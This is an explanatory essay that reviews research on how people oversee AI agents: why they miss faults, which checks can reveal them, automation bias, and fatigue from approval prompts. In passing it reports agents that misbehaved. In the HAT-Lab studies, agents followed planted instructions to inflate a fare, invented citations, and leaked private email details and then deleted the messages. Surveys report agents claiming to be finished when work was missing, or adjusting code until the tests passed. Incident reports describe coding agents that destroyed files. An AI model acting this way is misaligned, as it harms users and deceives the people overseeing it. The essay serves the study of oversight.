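Most notices on a screen are irrelevant to what the user is doing, and someone who read them all would get little done. Ignoring them can be a sign of skill. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a picture of a gorilla in fingerprints and asked professional analysts and novices to match the prints. The analysts were more likely than the novices to miss a large gorilla. Robson and Tangen attribute this to expertise, since the analysts had learned to ignore whatever did not help them compare prints.

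This is a strong defense of the people who ignored HAT-Lab's disclaimer. How much a notice should change someone's mind about a particular piece of work depends on how much more often it appears when something is wrong:

odds of a fault after the notice = odds before × P(notice | fault) / P(notice | no fault)

A static disclaimer appears whether or not the agent is compromised, so seeing it doesn't change the odds of a fault. By contrast, if an alert appeared in 80% of faulty tasks and 5% of sound ones (invented figures), it would be 16 times as likely in a faulty task, and seeing it would raise a 1% chance of a fault to about 14%. A disclaimer can still teach people that agents fail, but nearly two-thirds of the HAT-Lab participants already knew of problems with AI.

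The same reasoning does not excuse missing an inflated fare or an alert that responds to the agent's output, because both carry information about the task. People judge whether a message seems relevant before they know what it contains, so a habit that saves time on empty notices can also make them miss a useful one. The radiologists who missed the breast mass were concentrating on their assigned task, but the mass was still important to the patient.

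What experts filter out seems to depend on what their job has taught them to look for. In a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues describe, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. Unlike a gorilla in fingerprint analysis, a gun is relevant to the task. Users of AI agents may learn to notice an unfamiliar recipient or an unexpected payment if they come to treat checking for these as part of the work.

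A general expectation that something odd may happen is less useful than a specific one. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, Simons showed a new version of the gorilla video to an audience of vision scientists. Most of them knew the original, yet most still missed at least one of two other unexpected events. A warning that "agents can make mistakes" leaves users in much the same position because it does not tell them what to look for. By contrast, a traveler who wants to know who will receive their passport has a reason to read the request to send it.

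## Checks that cannot reveal the fault

People who check an agent's work can still miss a fault if the check would give the same result with or without it. In the simplest case, partial verification, the user finds that a sample of the work is sound and trusts the rest. The HAT-Lab participant did this when they trusted the bot after the first few results matched. An interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* would likewise ask a coding agent to build something, check a few functions and carry on without reading the code.

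### What a small sample can find

Suppose an agent fills a spreadsheet with 20 hotel prices and gets one wrong. If the error is equally likely to be in any row, a user who checks three rows finds it 15% of the time (3/20) and would have to check ten for an even chance. Three correct rows should therefore hardly change the user's mind. If they first put the chance of such an error at 20%, it is now

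(0.20 × 0.85) / (0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80) ≈ 17.5%

Sampling works much better when errors are common. With six wrong prices among the 20, three random rows would include at least one of them 68% of the time. So a small sample can show that an agent's work is generally poor, but it is unlikely to catch a single serious mistake.

These figures apply only if the user picks rows at random, but the HAT-Lab participant started at the top. If the errors cluster late in the sheet, checking the first three rows finds none. Some developers' experience suggests they might. One of the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) said that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent "starts doing random things". In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 37% of the 203 developers surveyed said they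 often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. Neither study measured where in the output the errors fell, but checking three rows from different parts of the sheet takes no longer than checking the first three.

People also choose to check the parts that are easy to check. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly. Nine checked the calculations and four compared the text with screenshots, often while missing errors elsewhere. One said they could check only "certain facts" and had to trust that the agent's search was complete. In six attempts at the aquarium task from the first study, the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and redoing the multiplication would not have revealed the estimate.

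### Faults that pass the tests

The main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* is unusually informative about people's checks because the researchers knew what would expose each fault. Each of the 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In every task, a coding agent wrote a function directly into the participant's file. In each round, one function was correct, one had a visible failure that made the automated tests fail, with a comment that pointed to the problem, and one had a silent fault that the tests did not catch.

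Participants' work had to pass a set of tests before they could hand it in. They could not see exactly what the tests covered, but the instructions explained that it was only basic functionality. Participants could also read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Passing the tests ruled out the visible failures, but half of the agent's original functions that passed were still faulty.

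In one task, the function had to calculate a gym member's total from charges, refunds and cancellations, but the faulty code silently ignored refunds. A user could rerun the supplied example, or sensibly test a cancelled charge, and still miss the fault. Testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would expose it, because the total should be zero and the faulty code returns $50.

One participant did nothing on their last silent-fault task, which leaves 71 cases. The researchers used the messages to the agent, the test inputs and the activity logs to work out how far each case got:

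| Stage | Cases that reached it | Share of the previous stage | Cases that stopped here, unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent fault in the code | 71 | – | 6 |
| Some check beyond the required tests | 65 | 92% | 23 |
| A check relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 62% | 5 |
| Evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 | 88% | 5 |
| Fault recognized | 30 | 86% | 4 |
| Fault fixed | 26 | 87% | – |

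Participants fixed two more faults in other ways, at least one of them by reading and editing the code. In total, they fixed 28 of 71 faults (39%).

In 23 of the 43 failures, more than at all the other stages combined, participants checked the agent's work but not for the right thing. They made only a generic check, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what for. Only six failures involved participants who were not already checking, so a reminder to check the agent's work would have been new advice only in those cases.

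The other losses are smaller but harder to attribute to lack of effort. In five cases, participants tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In another five, they produced output that exposed the fault but did not recognize what it meant.

Classifying a check as generic or relevant is partly a matter of judgment. One researcher coded all the participants' messages and test inputs. A second independently coded about a quarter of them and agreed with the first 75% of the time. The coding of individual cases is therefore somewhat uncertain, but coding errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 25 cases.

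Success also depended heavily on the fault. Participants fixed the fault in the billing task in 9 of 12 cases, but the one in a timetable task in only 1 of 12. The timetable code was meant to merge overlapping classes, but it also merged back-to-back ones, such as one ending at 10:00 and the next starting at 10:00. Someone who tested it with two overlapping classes and then two well-separated ones would have seen correct results both times. The 39% therefore describes these six faults, not how many faults programmers catch at work. One participant said the tasks felt low stakes, so some may also have tried less hard than they would at work.

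### Confidence, time and skill

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed the fault. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed it (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). After the first round, they saw how their solutions had performed, but their confidence barely fell.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 for faults they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people caught one silent fault and missed the other, and they rated their checking almost a point more thorough for the one they caught. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so catching a fault may have led them to think they had been more thorough.

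Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but the longer time includes correcting the code and testing it again. More time did not help much if people did not know what to look for. They spent longer on the timetable task than on the billing task (8.7 minutes against 6.1) but caught far fewer faults. Participants typed for a smaller share of the time when they succeeded, which fits with pausing to read and think. Neither gaze nor heart measurements reliably distinguished success from failure.

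Programming skill probably helped, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. These groups were small: the six beginners resolved about two faults in total, and the seven advanced programmers about eight. Li and colleagues report the opposite for technical expertise in HAT-Lab, but a programmer looking for a bug can use what they know to decide what to test.

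### What people learned from a failure

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent faults in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They were no more likely to make an extra check in the second round; over 91% did so in each. The researchers conclude that participants targeted their checks better and interpreted the results more effectively.

The evidence of improvement is stronger for interpreting results than for choosing checks. Relevant checks rose from 50.0% of cases to 62.9%, but this could easily be chance after accounting for differences between tasks (p = .170). The rise in recognized faults is much clearer (p = .005). In the first round, participants overlooked the fault in 4 of the 15 cases where they had revealing evidence, compared with 1 of 20 in the second. Just before the second round, they had seen which of their solutions were wrong, and one said this made them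 suspect "a trap in the questions". Someone who accepts faulty work from an agent in their job may never get such feedback.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between (p = .046). A visible failure may therefore make people more careful for one task, until a success reassures them, which would be vigilance degradation on a very small scale.

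This result is weak because only six people had a correct task in between. When the silent fault came before the visible failure in the same round, participants fixed it in 14 of 36 cases, or 39%. If the extra care had simply worn off, success should have fallen back to about that level. It fell to 9%, so something else about those six people, or the order in which they met the tasks, probably contributed. The researchers call the finding suggestive.

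### How developers decide that code is good enough

Developers at work face far more code than the participants in this experiment. Dhanorkar and colleagues held their interviews in July and August 2025, mostly with people at their own company, Microsoft. They identified four rules of thumb that developers use to review an agent's finished work:

- If the plan looks right, the agent's work probably is too.
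- If the tests pass, the code is correct.
- A quick look at the output or a summary of the changes will reveal any problems.
- It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects.

Each rule replaces a hard check with an easier one that misses some faults. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still get a step wrong. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants rejected only 9 of 23 wrong answers when they saw the process as a flowchart, compared with 15 of 23 when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The two displays came with different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

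Users who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects stop checking its work where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit", but a beginner in Go cannot recognize many of the mistakes that an experienced Go programmer would.

Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these rules are a necessary adaptation to the amount of code, not a sign of laziness. Most of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey would probably agree, since 69% said line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. To review that code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the changes, 38% relied on automated tests and 12% used another AI tool. Just over half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

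Scientists who program seem to rely on weaker checks. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, about half of the respondents ran the code to see whether it worked, 22.5% examined its output, and only 2.8% mentioned a test suite. Running the code can reveal a crash, but a billing function that ignores refunds can still run without an error.

One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that nobody would need to read the code if the tests fully captured the requirements, but that humans would have to take complete responsibility for those tests. Whether this is realistic depends on how well people can judge tests they did not write.

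Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related skill in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and raises an error if it isn't. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers ten correct functions each, with AI-written assertions, and about half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident about both. They could tell the two apart only weakly (d′ of about 0.6). Explanations in plain English did not help overall, and poor ones made programmers more confident.

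The paper opens with an example of why this is difficult. A function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer than some threshold. The AI-written assertion checks for such a pair only when the function answers "true", so a function that always answered "false" would pass every time. The assertion also skips pairs of equal numbers, so it could reject a correct answer for a list that contains the same number twice. Someone skimming it would see the right threshold and comparison, and might not check further.

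### Asking the agent to check itself

Users can also hand the checking to the agent. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues always tells the agent to run the tests and show the results, because these are easier to review than the code. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reports that the well-known programmers Simon Willison, Mitchell Hashimoto and Peter Steinberger also tell their agents to test their own work at the end. Armin Ronacher finds agents bad at writing tests but good at setting up the software that runs them.

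An agent that has misunderstood the task may write tests that contain the same mistake. If its code wrongly ignores refunds, it can write a test that expects them to be ignored, and the faulty code will pass. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that AI tools usually generate tests along with the code, so users now have to judge whether the tests capture what they wanted.

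*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) analyzes 249 trials in which agents submitted code that failed an independent evaluation. In some of these trials, the agents' own checks had passed. Because the researchers selected only failed trials, the analysis cannot show how often a passed check is misleading. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

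In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), language models converted programs from Python 2 to Python 3 and then judged whether the programs still behaved the same way. The same line of code can give different results in the two versions. For example, dividing 7 by 2 gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3. The models caught about 68% of these silent changes in their own conversions. Some explained the difference between the versions correctly but still concluded that the program's behavior had not changed.

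A check that catches 68% of faults is worth running if it takes little effort. Assuming no false alarms, a clean review would reduce a 20% chance of a fault to about 7%. But one model missed all of its own silent changes, so a clean review from that model would leave the chance at 20%. A user who doesn't know which kind of model they have cannot tell how much to rely on a clean review.

A model also seems to keep its blind spots when it reviews its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on wrong answers to questions about medical images, without revealing which model had produced them. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. If a model accepted 30% of another model's wrong answers, it would accept between 50% and 79% of its own. Each model judged the answers in a fresh conversation, so starting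 a new chat before asking for a review doesn't solve the problem.

Checking an answer with a different model can help, but that model may make the same mistakes. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviewers.

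An interface can make the agent's own verdict look like an independent check. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried a display that put a green check mark beside every requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong. Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with this display and 73% without it, which is not a meaningful difference in a study of 12 people. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the display and 3.6 without it. The display had other new features, so the check marks may not be the only cause.

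### When a passing check means something

A passing check is evidence that the work is sound only if faulty work would be less likely to pass. The tests in *Looks Fine to Me* missed every silent fault, so running them again could not reveal one. Before relying on a check, a user can ask what result it would give if the work were wrong. One participant did this in a task about merging labels such as "HIIT" and "hiit". They realized that the supplied example did not mix capital and lowercase letters, tried one that did, and found the fault.

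The expected answer has to come from the task, not from the agent's work. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt that tells agents reviewing their own code not to take the expected result from the code's output. Instead, they must restate the requirement, derive the correct output and compare it with what the code returns. This could catch a coding mistake, but is less likely to catch a misunderstanding that the agent repeats when it restates the requirement.

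Tests written before the agent started can show whether it has broken something that used to work. But according to *Building to the Test* (2026), if the agent can run those tests as it works, a passing score does not mean that it built what the user asked for, because it can adjust its work until it passes. An independent test that the agent has not seen avoids this problem.

Programmers can also check a test by deliberately putting a mistake in the code and seeing whether the test fails. Kaufman and colleagues used a measure of this kind to find out how many bugs each assertion could detect. Programmers' own ratings of how complete the assertions were correlated only weakly with this measure (0.18), so planting a mistake is probably more reliable than reading the test to judge whether it is thorough.

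The same reasoning applies outside programming. An agent asked whether it is sure about a fare may just repeat its mistake, but the user can catch the mistake by checking the airline's website. The fault was harder to detect in the HAT-Lab email task because the agent had deleted the messages in which it leaked private details. A user who looked through the mailbox afterwards might have found nothing wrong. To discover the leak, they would have needed a record that the agent could not delete.

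## Mistaking competence for safety

Some users see that an agent does good work and conclude that it is also safe, which is called algorithmic adherence. Good work is evidence of ability, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody has manipulated the agent or that the agent will stay within its task.

### Sound reasoning from a false price

In HAT-Lab's travel task, Li and colleagues planted an instruction that made the agent add $10 to the fare of one ride company, MetroHail, when comparing it with another, QuickRide. Suppose the real fares were $24 with QuickRide and $20 with MetroHail. The agent would report $24 for QuickRide and $30 for MetroHail, and correctly conclude from these figures that QuickRide was $6 cheaper. A user who checked the subtraction would find no error and pay $4 too much.

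An agent's ability can help an attack like this succeed. A weaker agent might overlook the planted instruction, or follow it so clumsily that the user noticed. All six models tested carried out the attacks at least 93.3% of the time. With the static disclaimer, only 7.9% of participants (about five people) reported anything unusual about the travel comparison.

An agent can do its task well and still do more than the task required, like the one that booked a flight but mentioned the user's heart surgery in the booking.

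Good work is a reason to expect fewer accidental mistakes from an agent, since capable agents make fewer of them. But it should hardly change the user's estimate of the odds of tampering. An attacker who wants the user to accept a false price has good reason to leave the rest of the answer intact, so a compromised agent is about as likely to produce polished work as a sound one.

### Signs of effort that cost a model nothing

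Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes a reason why people might trust a language model too readily. He starts from the theory of epistemic vigilance (Sperber et al., 2010), which holds that people monitor what others tell them for reasons to doubt it, such as hesitation or a hidden motive. If they find none, they provisionally accept it.

Judging reliability by outward signs works fairly well with other people, because many of those signs take knowledge or effort to produce. A language model produces the same signs easily. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals" because the model really is fluent and helpful, but these qualities don't indicate reliability the way they would in a person.

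| Cue | What it tends to indicate in a person | Why it indicates less in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent explanation | Organized knowledge of the subject | False answers can be just as polished |
| Confident tone | Knowledge, since good experts admit where theirs ends | The tone may not change where the training data was sparse |
| Warmth | Goodwill that costs time and attention | Warmth costs the model nothing |
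| Answer fitted to the question | Effort spent on the listener's situation | Fitting the answer is equally cheap |
| No visible self-interest | Little reason to mislead | The organization behind the model may still have a motive |

People have learned to discount advertising because they know that anyone can call a product the best and that the advertiser wants their money. An agent that recommends QuickRide doesn't give them either reason for doubt, because it appears to be helping and answers the question they asked.

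Conversation may strengthen the effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a human name or friendly voice can lead users to give a system more credibility than its technical abilities justify. Maynard adds that someone who is both warm and articulate would normally pass for a trustworthy expert. Users may respond this way even when they know they are talking to software.

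Maynard presents all this as a hypothesis that nobody has directly tested. The effect of fluency has the most support. He cites earlier research in which people judged statements to be truer when they were easier to process, even if they knew facts that contradicted the statements. Explicit warnings did not remove the effect. Nobody has tested whether fluent text from an AI gains more credibility than equally fluent text from a person, or whether hedges and hesitations would make users more careful, as he suggests.

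According to DHInsights, a healthcare technology publication, participants in an MIT Media Lab study read answers to medical questions without knowing whether a physician or an AI had written them. They found the AI's answers more thorough and easier to understand, and preferred them even when they were wrong. Since participants didn't know the source, the preference can't have come from a general trust in AI, but it could have come from the answers' apparent thoroughness as much as their fluent style.

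Other research has also left the role of fluency open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that this happened even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. People may trust the AI, having an answer available may make committing to one feel easier, or fluency may suppress the feeling of uncertainty that would normally make them pause. An experiment could help separate these explanations by giving two groups the same inflated fare, one in polished prose and the other in clumsy prose.

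### Whether experts did worse in HAT-Lab

Li and colleagues report that technical experts noticed the attacks less often than other participants, and call this the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the agent's output but assume the agent itself is working properly, which would make them especially prone to algorithmic adherence.

| Warning or task | Domain professionals | General users |
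|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | 6.8% (14 of 207 tasks) | 9.6% (33 of 342) |
| Persistent reminder | 18.4% (16 of 87) | 21.5% (20 of 93) |
| Interruptive alert | 22.2% (14 of 63) | 26.5% (31 of 117) |
| Suggest a software library | 0.0% (0 of 22) | 8.1% (3 of 37) |
| Assess a candidate's code | 9.1% (2 of 22) | 13.5% (5 of 37) |

The paper gives only the percentages and, for the first three rows, the number of people. The counts are calculated from these. For the two coding tasks, group sizes of 22 and 37 fit the percentages.

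The difference under the static disclaimer could easily be chance. A simple test gives a p-value of about .24, and a rough 95% interval runs from 7.5 percentage points worse for the professionals to 2 points better. The professionals also had lower rates with the other two warnings, but combining all three groups only lowers the p-value to about .17. These calculations treat every task as independent, but each person did three, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

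The coding results look more dramatic but are based on even fewer answers. If two of the 22 professionals had noticed something in the library task, the professionals would have outperformed the general users. In the other task, one more detection would have made the groups nearly equal.

The groups also don't separate experts from laypeople very well. Li and colleagues define domain professionals by advanced IT or coding expertise, but most of the nine tasks involved things like cover letters, travel and email. The coding tasks were supposed to go to people with a relevant background, which could include general users with several years of coding experience, so both groups may have known how to program on those tasks.

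The researchers also did not measure the mechanism they propose. They point out that participants who noticed an attack had started with lower trust in AI, but this comparison includes all participants and doesn't show that experts trusted the agent more. Professionals might also have said "yes" less often because they were used to oddities in AI output.

### The education result

The difference by education is harder to dismiss. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 17 of 366 tasks (4.64%), compared with 58 of 543 (10.68%) for everyone else (p = .0028). Li and colleagues tested ten factors, which makes a chance finding more likely, but the p-value is still .028 after a strict correction that multiplies it by ten.

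This doesn't show that education makes people easier to deceive. Participants with higher degrees were probably older, and people aged 35 or over were less likely to notice than younger ones (5.49% against 9.43%). The analysis considered each factor separately, so the two effects may overlap. Age is unlikely to explain the whole education gap, because the difference by age is smaller.

The mix of warnings could also matter, since the three groups differed greatly in size and people noticed far more with the reminder or the alert than with the static disclaimer. If everyone with a higher degree had received the disclaimer, the warnings alone would have produced rates of about 9% for them and 18% for the others. That is unlikely, and a smaller imbalance would explain only part of the result. Participants with higher degrees may also have been more likely to get the medical and coding tasks.

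Li and colleagues treat the education result as further support for the Expert's Paradox, but a doctorate in history doesn't make someone an expert on taxi fares or software packages. The result is a reason to study educated users more closely and not to assume that they can look after themselves.

### What people do with wrong advice

Experiments with known errors provide clearer evidence. In a randomized trial registered as *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations were free of errors for half of the physicians, but for the other half the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

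*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians scored 84.9% on average with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians who received flawed recommendations also named the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

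These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the harm was confined to those three, the physicians lost about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who saw the errors may have been greater. Because the trial had no group without AI, it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped without solving the problem.

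In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) compared people with and without an AI assistant in three experiments with 1,372 participants. The researchers used puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and varied whether the assistant's advice was right. Accurate advice improved performance, while faulty advice made it worse than having no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

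Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to describe people adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and letting it override their own judgment. Handing over a calculation isn't surrender if the user still evaluates the result. In their third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that the bonus and feedback together raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20% to 42%. People can therefore scrutinize AI answers more than they usually do, but these participants still failed to reject most of the faulty advice. Because the same participants got both the bonus and the feedback, it is unclear which helped.

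Evidence attached to an answer can make wrong advice harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

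In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign how convincing the sources were, so questions with misleading sources may have been harder.

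Relying on the sources was sensible on average. The AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting source, and 65.8% when they did not. But sources that help users spot accidental errors can be worthless against manipulation. In HAT-Lab's search task, the compromised agent invented citations as part of the attack, which would have falsely reassured a user who took their presence as a sign of careful work.

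None of these experiments isolates algorithmic adherence. They gave participants wrong answers but didn't test whether participants took good performance as proof that nobody had tampered with the system. The results do show that people often follow a capable assistant into errors, including people trained to evaluate it.

### When expertise protects

Experienced people defer to bad advice less often than novices, but they still do it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 19.8% for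 the inexperienced, 24.8% for those with moderate experience and 45.5% for the very experienced.

The suggestion was a category on a standard scale, so people can defer strongly to an AI even without fluent prose. The early run of correct suggestions may have contributed to the radiologists' deference, but all of them saw it, so the experiment can't show how much.

Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable to AI influence, which he calls the "intelligent user trap". They use AI more, may be overconfident that they would catch a problem, and may be better at justifying what it has led them to believe. He stresses that this is untested. HAT-Lab's education result fits the idea, but its frequent AI users did not do clearly worse than the others (7.95% against 10.26%, p = .209). Shaw and Nave found evidence against it: people who scored lower on fluid intelligence, or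 who enjoyed effortful thinking less, surrendered to AI more. Maynard also expects strong expertise to offer some protection within its field.

That protection depends partly on when the expert sees the AI's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians resisted misleading AI explanations better than laypeople did, but deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own. The dermatology physicians answered first, so they had their own judgment to defend. Someone who delegates a task to an agent usually sees the agent's answer first and may never work out their own.

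Expertise also has to be relevant to the particular fault, as programming skill probably was in *Looks Fine to Me*. In HAT-Lab's medical task, a doctor who knew how the depression questionnaire worked could have added up the answers and found that the agent's score was too high. To recognize the malicious package in the library task, users had to know the name of the genuine one, which someone with general programming skill might not know. Even an expert in travel planning would have to look up MetroHail's current fare.

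## Accepting a known risk because the agent is useful

Some users notice a risk, understand it and carry on because the agent saves them so much work. This is utility override, the only one of the six failure modes in which the user already knows what a good warning would tell them. HAT-Lab produced little evidence of it, but developers describe it openly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approve agent-written code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 46% feared being blamed for code that they only partly understood or that no longer felt like their own.

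Going ahead despite a known risk is sometimes reasonable, because checking takes time and someone who checked everything an agent did might as well do the work themselves.

### When a check is worth making

Suppose the agent's work contains a fault with probability p, a check would catch the fault with probability d, an uncaught fault costs L, and the check costs c. Without a check, the user loses p × L on average. With one, they pay c and still lose p × (1 − d) × L on average, because some faults get past them. The check is therefore worth making when

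p × d × L > c

Suppose a fault takes 100 minutes to fix and a one-minute check catches half of all faults. The check saves an average of 50 minutes per faulty task, so checking every task saves time overall only if more than 2% of tasks have a fault. If one task in 100 has a fault, a user who checks all 100 spends 100 minutes to save an average of 50.

| Check (each takes one minute) | d | L | Worth making if p exceeds |
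|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half of all faults | 0.5 | 100 minutes | 2% |
| Covers three random rows out of 20, one of them wrong | 0.15 | 100 minutes | 6.7% |
| Catches half of all faults, with a week's work at stake | 0.5 | 2,400 minutes | 0.08% |
| Gives the same result with or without the fault | 0 | any | never |

The rule assumes that catching a fault avoids the whole loss and that users have a reasonable idea of all four numbers. But the effort of checking is the only one they experience every time, and they have to guess how often the agent fails, how good their check is and how bad a failure would be.

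### The case for ignoring security advice

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, used this kind of calculation to defend people who ignore security advice, whom experts often considered lazy or ignorant of the danger. Herley argued that the advice wasn't worth following, because everyone who follows it spends time on it every day, while only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit.

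In one of Herley's examples, an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. That averages six minutes per user per year, so even advice that prevented every attack would have to take less than a second a day to save users time overall. He also used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, which at 10 hours per victim averages 2.2 minutes per user. Someone who spent one minute a day inspecting web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, 164 times the average time lost to phishing.

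He also examined certificate warnings, which browsers show when they cannot confirm a website's identity. He found no evidence that these warnings had ever saved a user from harm. Almost all of them came from legitimate sites with a technical fault, such as an expired certificate, so users had learned from experience that the warnings were a nuisance.

Much of this applies to AI agents. A designer who adds another prompt usually gives no weight to the user's time, and attention given to one message is unavailable for the next. Herley's account also explains why telling people about the worst possible outcome often doesn't change what they do, since usually nothing happens when they ignore a warning.

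Herley's evidence has limits, some of which he acknowledges. Data on how often attacks succeeded was scarce, and he counted only the harm that occurred despite the precautions people took. Certificate warnings, for example, may deter attacks that would otherwise be common, so the number of users they have visibly saved may understate their value. He accepted that much security advice is beneficial and noted that his paper should not encourage anyone to ignore it.

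Users of agents may also face greater risk than Herley's users did. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said they step in because the agent has changed more than they requested. They did not say how often this happens, but it is surely more often than falling for a phishing site, which is a once-in-a-lifetime event. Banks also usually refunded money stolen from Herley's users, but no refund can replace a folder of family photographs that an agent has deleted.

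### Turning off the prompts

Users can accept a whole session's risks in advance by letting the agent act without asking. Developers call this "YOLO mode", for "you only live once". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has such a setting. It also has an "auto mode", in which a language model decides whether to approve each action. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often offer an automatic reviewer like this as the only alternative to asking the user, and that users may have little or no control over how it decides.

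Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most (205) were issues that users had posted on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. The others came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

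They then sorted the causes by whether the model, the user or the harness had contributed. The harness is the program that carries out the model's actions and enforces limits on them.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Model: took a wrong action, ignored instructions or obeyed an attacker | 168 |
| Harness: its safeguards failed or its rules did not suit the task | 218 |
| User review, in total | 105 |
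| User review: the user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| User review: the prompt did not show what the action would do | 31 |

Many reports had more than one cause, and at least six involved both problems with user review. The researchers developed the categories by hand from 100 reports, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had hurt anyone, so the 80 reports are not a count of harmful incidents. The counts also can't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because people rarely post about sessions that went well and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were for each of the 80 reports. The counts do show that automatic approval comes up far more often than unclear prompts when user review is part of the problem.

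Zhong and colleagues explain that users who turn on automatic approval accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. Suppose there are 300 prompts, each takes 10 seconds to read, and a careful reader catches half of the harmful actions. Reading every prompt takes 50 minutes. If each harmful action that gets through would waste 100 minutes, reading the prompts saves time only if the average session contains more than one harmful action. Someone who expects fewer has a reasonable case for turning the prompts off, provided that no harmful action could do more damage than that.

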